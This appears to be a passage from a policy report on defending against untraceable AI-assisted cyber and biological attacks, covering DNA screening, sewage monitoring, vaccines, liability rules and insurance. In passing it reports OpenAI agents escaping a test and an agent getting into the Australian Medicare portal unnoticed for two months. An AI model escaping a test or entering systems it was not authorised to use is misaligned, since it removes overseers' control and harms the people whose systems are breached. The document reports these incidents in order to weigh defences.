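The proposed cut is a good reason to worry about defences, but it doesn't show that restrictions on AI are taking money from repairs. Keeping a model private costs the government very little, and the Stimson Center doesn't estimate how much money this diverts from repairs. Restrictions can also make repairs more useful. In the original timetable, extending the buffer by 90 days would cut the share of exposed machines from 56% to 28%.

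Badly designed restrictions can hurt defenders. After Amazon's warning about Fable 5, the US government barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't easily comply without withdrawing the models from everyone, and they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but doesn't want it to become the normal way to deal with new models.

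CSIS also wants more money for defence, but is more comfortable with government controls. It supports a 30-day government review of the most advanced models before their release. It wants Congress to fund repairs at open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which it expects to improve slowly without help. It also wants Congress to require companies to look for flaws and patch them, or at least to give them strong incentives to do so. CSIS adds that the government could set minimum security standards for all the software it buys.

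Much of the new effort goes into finding flaws and preparing patches. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to identify flaws and distribute tested patches. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate how flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure are reported and repaired. Both could relieve overworked maintainers.

CSIS expects upgrades to utilities' old control systems to be expensive and sometimes to require custom solutions. A small water company that can't keep up with the patches it already receives may benefit more from an engineer who can install them than from a national programme that supplies more patches.

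## What would protect people from an untraceable AI-assisted biological attack?

As Amodei argued in the dispute over open weights, developing and distributing a defence against a weaponised virus could take years. Meanwhile, the virus can spread without further effort by the attacker, so one successful biological attack could do far more harm than the cyberattacks discussed so far.

### The Belfer Center's strategy

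In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues proposed an American strategy for this problem in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They argue that neither punishment nor denial is enough to deter biological attacks.

The threat of punishment is a weak deterrent because investigators may not know for a long time whether an outbreak was natural, an accident or an attack. Even if they confirm an attack, the culprit may be a small group with nothing to retaliate against, or a government willing to risk retaliation.

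Denial here means keeping attackers from getting biological weapons or from achieving anything with them. Denial is easier with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes expensive facilities that leave detectable traces. Biological weapons have no such bottleneck, because many dangerous organisms exist in nature and the tools for making weapons are also used in medical research. Companies that sell DNA can turn away an amateur, but a government with its own laboratories doesn't need to buy from them.

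Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a cycle of six activities instead:

- Prevention includes testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities and screening DNA orders.
- Detection means finding outbreaks early, for example by testing sewage.
- Attribution means working out whether somebody caused the outbreak, and who.
- Readiness means signing contracts with laboratories and factories before an emergency.
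- Response means running drug trials and distributing tests, masks and treatments during one.
- Resilience, in their narrower sense, is the lasting ability to limit harm and recover, which includes secure supplies of medicines.

Each activity should make the others easier. If a sewage sample reveals a new virus, for instance, vaccine designers can get its genetic sequence from the sample and investigators can get some evidence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect attackers to see these efforts and lose confidence that an attack would succeed, spread widely or gain them anything.

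The strategy is closer to older ideas than its name suggests. Screening DNA orders is a form of denial, and better attribution makes punishment more credible. The main change is planning for some attacks to get through.

### Why the strategy still includes attribution

Attribution has been slow. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that it took nearly 20 years to establish that an accident at a Soviet weapons plant caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 64 people. American investigators took until 2008 to attribute the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, who died before a court could test the evidence. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

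Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want faster attribution partly because an attacker who fears exposure may hold back. But attribution is also useful when nobody can punish the culprit. If officials know an outbreak was deliberate, they can prepare for a second attack. Knowing how somebody altered a pathogen may also help doctors choose a treatment.

One promising method traces engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it. Genetic engineers tend to reuse the same building blocks and ways of joining them, which leaves a kind of signature in the DNA. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered DNA samples.

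But such a system can recognise only laboratories in its training data, and most of those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are missing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data. Even then, a secret group that had never published anything would be missing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks the United States is "still not fully ready" to determine who was responsible for the next attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

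### How much AI helps a novice

The attackers experts worry about most include groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The cult had also tried several times to make biological weapons. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think these attempts failed because of specific gaps in the cult's knowledge, which today's AI could plausibly fill.

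*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the largest public test of whether AI gives beginners practical laboratory skills. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

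All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers arranged for these models to run without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. In that respect, the models resembled a downloaded model whose user has removed its safeguards.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

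The trial can't rule out that AI substantially helps people complete the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a complete project.

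It is even weaker evidence about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so the novices' clumsiness was not the only obstacle. In one comparison, a 2026 model gave the right advice where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong materials and method.

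Better advice may still not be enough, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

More recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist who advised the Belfer team, thinks chatbots' effect on the present danger is "relatively limited" and is more worried about models trained directly on genetic data, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes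 that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most when the attacker can't be traced. Epoch AI estimates that they are about four months behind the best closed models in general ability. If that is right, the best open-weight models are already more capable overall than the models in the trial. They may not be better at biology, and nobody has repeated the trial with them.

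### Many attempts with a small chance of success

Even if almost every attempt fails, enough attempts can make a success likely. Suppose 100 groups each try once, independently, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If better defences cut each group's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%.

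| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Modest help from AI can matter in this calculation. If it raised each group's chance of success from 1% to 1.4%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would rise from 63% to about 76%. The 1.4-fold increase comes from the novice trial and is only an illustration, since the trial measured laboratory tasks, not attacks.

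Real attempts aren't fully independent. If every group lacks the same skill, all of them may fail, and a model that supplies that skill could help them all at once. A group that learns from its failures may do better next time, but each failure also gives the police another chance to find it.

People probably attempt biological attacks much less often than cybercrime. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that criminals can make a living from ransomware, while biological weapons offer no comparable business. Defenders still can't count on every attempt failing, so they also have to limit the harm from any attack that succeeds.

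Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks, each with a 1% chance of success, and each successful attack would kill 10,000 people. On average, one attack would succeed and 10,000 people would die. Cutting the chance of success to 0.1% reduces the expected deaths to 1,000. If early detection and treatment also prevent 90% of the deaths in any successful attack, the figure falls to 100. RAND similarly warns that no single safeguard can stop people from using AI to try to develop weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

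### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse a dangerous request without knowing what the customer plans to do with it. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which software compares the order with lists of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Staff review any close match and sometimes ask the customer for more information. The company also has the customer's details, so an attacker who places a suspicious order risks more than a hacker whose password guess fails.

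Screening works less well against sequences that don't resemble anything on the lists. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening systems and found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past them. After software updates, the systems caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to remain harmful. That is a large improvement, but the 97% figure measures how well the software recognises certain sequences, not what share of attackers it would stop.

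*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports large differences in how DNA suppliers screen orders. A supplier that sees only its own orders can also miss a pattern that would show up if suppliers pooled their records. Some laboratories now have small machines that make DNA on site, where no supplier checks the sequence. Manufacturers could build screening into these machines and restrict who can use them.

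The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better screening could stop many amateurs, but it would do little against a government that makes its own DNA or an attacker who already has a natural pathogen.

### Finding an outbreak in sewage

Infected people shed traces of many viruses and bacteria into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. Testing sewage can therefore reveal an outbreak early, regardless of who or what started it.

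The American sewage monitoring system, built during the COVID-19 pandemic, covers about 42% of the population. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that it has given four to seven days' warning before a surge in patients. If infections double every four days, four days' warning lets officials act when half as many people are infected as when the surge begins, and seven days' warning lets them act when fewer than a third as many are.

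But the system mostly tests for pathogens it already knows about, so it can't reliably find a new or engineered one. A more general method reads all the genetic material in a sample and looks for anything unusual. According to *Revealing the hidden burden*, this can detect new viruses without prior knowledge of them.

Respiratory viruses, which could cause some of the worst pandemics, are hard to detect in wastewater. *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance for respiratory viruses* reports that gut bacteria were much easier to detect in Louisville, Kentucky, because people shed far more of them into the sewers. Rare organisms can also be hard to detect among common ones. In samples described in *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance*, the common gut bacterium *E. coli* made up about 1% of the genetic fragments, while *Candida auris*, a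 dangerous fungus, made up less than 0.001% and was almost undetectable.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want laboratories to offer next-day sequencing of priority samples at sites covering 80% of the population within five years. They also want a permanent fund for monitoring, because Congress tends to provide money only after an emergency begins. In 2025, however, the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to the main federal grants for state and local disease monitoring. A federal court has blocked the cuts in 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues.

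An early warning saves nobody by itself. It helps only if officials trust it enough to act and have something useful to do.

### Masks and cleaner air

Masks can protect people from an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask common in hospitals, must filter out at least 95% of test particles. Suppose a nurse wears a perfectly fitting N95 for 80% of her time near patients. She breathes in 5% of the particles during that time and all of them during the rest, so her total exposure falls by 76%. Wearing the mask more consistently would reduce her exposure more than buying a better filter.

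Getting a whole population to wear masks is harder. In a large randomised trial in rural Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign with free masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by roughly a tenth. Most people in the trial still went without a mask, and many of the masks were simpler than an N95, so the result is better evidence about mask campaigns than about the best protection a mask can give.

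Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light don't rely on people changing their behaviour. Unlike mask campaigns and vaccines, they also work before anyone knows there is an outbreak. In an experiment in a room-sized chamber, a type of ultraviolet light considered safer for skin and eyes reduced live bacteria in the air by about 98%. The evidence that such equipment prevents infections in ordinary buildings is much weaker. People can also still be infected in places without it, or by someone coughing a foot away.

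Masks and cleaner air also help against ordinary diseases. A school that installs air filters may have fewer children off sick with flu, which makes the filters easier to justify than a defence that helps only in a rare attack.

### Vaccines and treatments

COVID-19 showed that scientists can develop a vaccine quickly, but that it can still take a long time to reach everyone. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and designed vaccine candidates within days. The first vaccines to complete large trials received authorisation that December, and two of them had prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in those trials. Producing enough for the whole United States took about another year, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

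One proposal is to reserve factories, laboratories and computing power in advance. It is modelled on an American programme from 1951 in which airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency and get government business in return. The military has called on the airlines three times, most recently for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. A similar arrangement could save weeks of negotiation, though a factory set up for one kind of vaccine may not be able to make another.

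AI may also speed up the design of medicines. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to help with this and to prevent misuse, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. But faster design does little to shorten safety trials or manufacturing.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international group that funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow without other defences. If infections double every four days, one case becomes more than 33 million in 100 days. If masks, cleaner air and isolation slow the doubling to every ten days, one case becomes about 1,000. Real epidemics don't grow so regularly, but slowing the spread makes a later vaccine far more valuable.

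Doctors may be able to use existing medicines sooner. In June 2020, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major hospitals to permanently keep staff and contracts in place for such trials. None of this work requires knowing who released a pathogen, but doctors need a sample of it and some idea of how it causes disease.

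### Which attackers would good defences discourage?

The answer depends on what the attacker wants, as with recovery from cyberattacks. Suppose a government wants to weaken a rival's army and economy. It would gain 100 from a severe epidemic, has a 50% chance of causing one, and would spend 10 on the attempt. Its expected profit is 40. If the rival can prevent 90% of the harm, the gain from an epidemic falls to 10 and the government expects to lose 5.

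A group satisfied with any deaths may still value the smaller attack at 100, so its expected profit would remain 40 even if vaccines saved many people. To discourage that group at the same costs, defenders would have to reduce its chance of success below 10%. DNA screening may therefore discourage it more than a faster vaccine would. This assumes that failure puts the group off, but Aum Shinrikyo kept trying after its biological weapons failed, then attacked with nerve gas.

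An attacker who wants to cause panic may need very few victims. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others, but the clean-up cost billions of dollars. Antibiotics can save people who have inhaled anthrax if treatment starts early enough, but contaminated buildings still have to be cleaned before they can reopen.

Many governments have also avoided biological weapons because using them would bring disgrace and because a contagious disease could spread back to their own people. Better defences could weaken the second reason, since a government that can vaccinate its population quickly has less to fear from an epidemic it starts. Its rivals then have more reason to want a reliable way to identify attackers.

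An attacker who finds people too well protected could turn to crops or livestock. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include an attack on staple crops among their three main scenarios. Wheat stem rust, a natural fungus, already destroys about 5.5 million tonnes of wheat a year. Masks and human vaccines would not stop a deliberately spread crop disease, and sewage monitoring might miss it. Farmers would need resistant varieties, regular inspections and enough stored food to get through a bad harvest.

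## Who can be held responsible when the attacker cannot be found?

Most of the defences described so far depend on companies other than the victim. A DNA supplier has to check its orders, a software maker has to write patches, and an AI developer has to guard its weights. This work costs money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A government can fine a company that doesn't do it, even without knowing who carried out the attack. A strategy of denial therefore still relies on the threat of punishment, but against identifiable companies that neglect their defences.

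### Why companies spend too little on other people's safety

Suppose a software maker can repair a flaw for $1 million. If it doesn't, hackers will cost its customers $10 million, but the maker will lose only $200,000 in sales, so it saves $800,000 by leaving the flaw alone. The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model have the same problem when they ignore the danger their bags create for others.

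Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and usually want that party to pay if the harm occurs. Card fraud shows what can happen when someone else pays. American banks generally had to refund disputed transactions, while British banks could often blame the customer. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British bank staff became careless as a result, and that British banks suffered more fraud than American ones despite spending more on security.

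Competition can make this worse. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in biosecurity, because a firm that pays for safeguards has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. They cite a review of about 370 biological AI models in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguards.

### The argument from hardware security

*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2020) applies this reasoning to computer chips. Some attacks on chips leave no sign that the victim would notice, so the attacker has little fear of prosecution. Hastings argues that it would be more efficient to make vendors close security holes than to leave them open and prosecute attackers later. Buyers can't make vendors do this, since they usually can't tell a secure chip from an insecure one and so won't pay extra for security.

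One example is Rowhammer, a flaw in computer memory that researchers described in 2014. A program that repeatedly reads the same row of memory can change the data in neighbouring rows, and a year later researchers had turned this into a working attack. Users could protect themselves only by making the memory refresh more often, up to seven times as often in the worst case, which would slow the computer and use more energy. The makers of memory chips and the makers of the controllers that manage them could each say the other should fix it.

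Both belonged to JEDEC, a trade body that sets standards for memory, and so did many of their large customers. In 2014 JEDEC published a standard with an optional defence, which some manufacturers also added to products that the standard didn't cover. Attackers could still overwhelm the defence by targeting many rows at once.

Hastings wants governments to hold vendors liable and correct market failures, but to leave the design of defences to vendors, because they know their products better. Users would still have to install patches, and the police would still pursue attackers when they could.

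### What the law required in late 2026

By November 2026, the European Union had the broadest set of security duties. Its NIS2 directive covers organisations that provide important services, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of connected products. Its AI Act adds duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

In the United States, AI developers' main duties come from state law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Illinois law closely resembles California's law and New York's RAISE Act but also requires independent audits.

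| Rule | Who has duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health | Manage risks, keep backups, check suppliers, give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | For "essential" organisations, at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National laws were due in October 2024 |
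| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software | Design products securely, provide patches, report flaws that attackers are exploiting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Reporting from September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
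| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, hire an auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |

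The American fines are small for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act would be $600 million. The publicity from a lawsuit might worry such a company more than the American fine.

Illinois also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights were stolen wouldn't have to report the theft on that ground until somebody was hurt. Even then, if nobody could identify the attacker or the model used, the developer might never learn that it had to report it. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, since it injured nobody.

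### Rules on synthetic DNA

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its framework for screening DNA orders with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues had found that most screening ignored orders shorter than 200 nucleotides. Suppliers must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

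The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A machine must reject any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

An institution can lose its federal funding immediately for a violation and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise their laboratories. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

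The federal screening policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that sells only to them can skip the screening and charge less, and terrorists are unlikely to buy with federal funding. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the duties to every supplier. Two bipartisan bills would move in that direction, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, which would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. A law would also be harder for the next president to withdraw.

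Other governments had made less use of binding rules. British screening guidance from 2024 was voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make suppliers verify that customers have a legitimate need for dangerous sequences. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to keep selling in the United States. This incentive is strongest for suppliers with many American customers.

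### Comparing forms of liability

Fines punish a company for breaking a rule. Liability makes it compensate victims after a disaster, which can give it a reason to take precautions that no rule requires.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses a company's DNA to do $1 billion of harm. Basic screening costs the company $2 million a year and reduces the chance to 0.4%. Thorough screening costs $3 million a year and reduces it to 0.2%. The screening cost plus the expected harm is $10 million a year with no screening, $6 million with basic screening and $5 million with thorough screening, so thorough screening is best for society. The table uses these invented numbers to show the company's own expected cost under different rules.

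| Rule | No screening | Basic screening | Thorough screening | Company's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | $3 million | None |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $6 million | $5 million | Thorough |
| Negligence, if courts consider basic screening reasonable | $10 million | $2 million | $3 million | Basic |
| Strict liability, but victims can trace the DNA only one time in five | $2 million | $2.8 million | $3.4 million | None |
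| Strict liability, but the company can pay only $100 million | $1 million | $2.4 million | $3.2 million | None |

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it has no reason to take more care than the courts expect. Both rules fail if victims can't link the harm to the company, or if the company would go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

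Sherwood-Randall and colleagues compare the two approaches for AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. At present, American victims would generally have to sue under ordinary state law and show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused their injury. Causation is especially hard to prove when the attacker is unknown, because investigators may not find out which model he used.

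One template for a negligence rule is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety plan, test the models before release and be able to shut them down completely. After a disaster, a developer that had kept an adequate plan in good faith could have used it in its defence. The law would have presumed that a developer without such a plan was negligent unless it proved otherwise.

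Supporters of strict liability compare AI to a wild animal. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbour, even if the owner took great care with the cage. Training and filters likewise reduce the danger from an AI model but can't make its behaviour fully predictable. The comparison fits the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July, but it is less convincing when a stranger downloads a model and deliberately uses it in an attack.

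Developers might also claim protection under Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think this defence is weak because an AI model produces its own output, but they want Congress to settle the matter. Legal scholars disagree about whether liability for harmful output would restrict free speech.

The Belfer team would use liability only as a backstop to safety tests and controls on access. It also describes a rule that wouldn't require anyone to trace an attack. The government could penalise a company for giving a customer access without proper identity checks, even if the company made an honest mistake. American sanctions law already works this way for companies that do business with sanctioned people.

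### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken specified precautions. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest offering a safe harbour, tax credits and preference for government contracts to developers that exceed the basic requirements and pass an independent audit. With a safe harbour, a company knows in advance what it has to do, but it might do nothing more, even if the required precautions become outdated.

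In November 2026 the Trump administration considered liability relief with fewer conditions. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A month later it asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Officials thought fear of penalties was discouraging companies from sharing information.

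Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force also urged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. It seems unfair to punish a company for failing to stop an attack that nobody could have expected a year earlier, but a negligence rule can already allow for this because a court asks what was reasonable at the time. Relief for everyone would also protect companies that hadn't turned on multi-factor authentication. The administration could avoid this by offering relief only to companies that had basic defences in place and report the attack promptly.

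Insurance can help when companies can't pay. If the DNA supplier had to buy $1 billion of liability cover, an insurer that could check its screening might charge $10 million a year without screening and $2 million with thorough screening. The supplier would then choose thorough screening. If the insurer couldn't check and charged every supplier the same, the supplier would save money by not screening.

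Insurers also need data on past losses to set prices. Hastings says there is too little accurate public information about cyberattacks to do this well, and there is almost none about biological attacks that used AI.

Insurance can make attribution matter again. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because they blamed Russia and the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude some state-backed cyberattacks from their standard cyber policies. A company with such a policy may not know whether it is covered until someone identifies the attacker.

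### Who escapes these duties?

These rules do little about someone who anonymously uploads a dangerous model, although the EU can fine the original developer if it broke the AI Act. The Act also applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe. A company with European customers has a reason to comply, but one that only posts free weights online may have no European office or income to lose.

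If tougher rules lead careful DNA suppliers to turn away suspicious orders, those customers can look for a supplier the rules don't cover. Similarly, a developer below Illinois's revenue threshold has fewer duties even if its model is as dangerous as a larger competitor's.

NIS2 exempts most organisations with fewer than 50 employees and modest turnover. This spares them the cost of compliance, but it also leaves out many of the small utilities that hackers find easiest to attack. Requiring them to comply would achieve little if they can't afford the staff to do it.

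The Cyber Resilience Act tries to spare open-source volunteers. It generally exempts software developed without any commercial purpose, and makes a company that includes such software in its own product responsible for the result. This puts the cost on the company that earns money from the product, but it could also send volunteers even more reports and requests unless companies pay for repairs or write the patches themselves.

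Most of the Act's duties cover only products sold from December 2027 onwards, unless the manufacturer substantially changes an older one. So a water company with a 15-year-old control computer still has no right to a patch.

### When companies comply without becoming safer

A company can satisfy a rule without becoming much harder to attack. In Illinois, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. This may encourage developers to promise less. Auditors check whether the developer met the law's requirements, but that may not show whether its precautions would stop a determined thief.

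The law gives the auditors some independence. They must have access to the unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can remove sensitive parts of the report before publishing it.

The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously. The companies may have wanted their competitors to meet the standards they already followed themselves. They may also have preferred one familiar set of duties to the emerging "patchwork" of state laws that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* describes (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Either way, their support suggests they didn't expect the law to force expensive changes.

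Reporting deadlines can also reward developers for not noticing incidents. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI took about two months to notice that one of its agents had got into the Australian Medicare portal, so a similar reporting period wouldn't have started until August. A developer that monitors its agents less closely will have fewer incidents to report. Regulators can counter this by requiring monitoring as well as reports.

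### Have such duties worked?

Most of these rules were too new in November 2026 to show results. Illinois had yet to receive its first audit, and manufacturers had been reporting exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act for only two months. NIS2 was older, but in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for adopting it, the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states that had not fully done so.

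Laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data have a longer record. American states adopted them at different times, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare states before and after adoption. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. This doesn't show that thieves stopped trying, because companies may have protected the data better or customers may have cancelled their cards sooner.

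A reduction of that size would be welcome for identity theft, which causes many small losses, but much less reassuring for biological attacks. The new DNA policy has larger penalties and more specific duties than the breach laws, so it may have a larger effect. A good early test would be for inspectors to place disguised orders for dangerous sequences and count how many suppliers refuse them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to test suppliers and their screening software this way.
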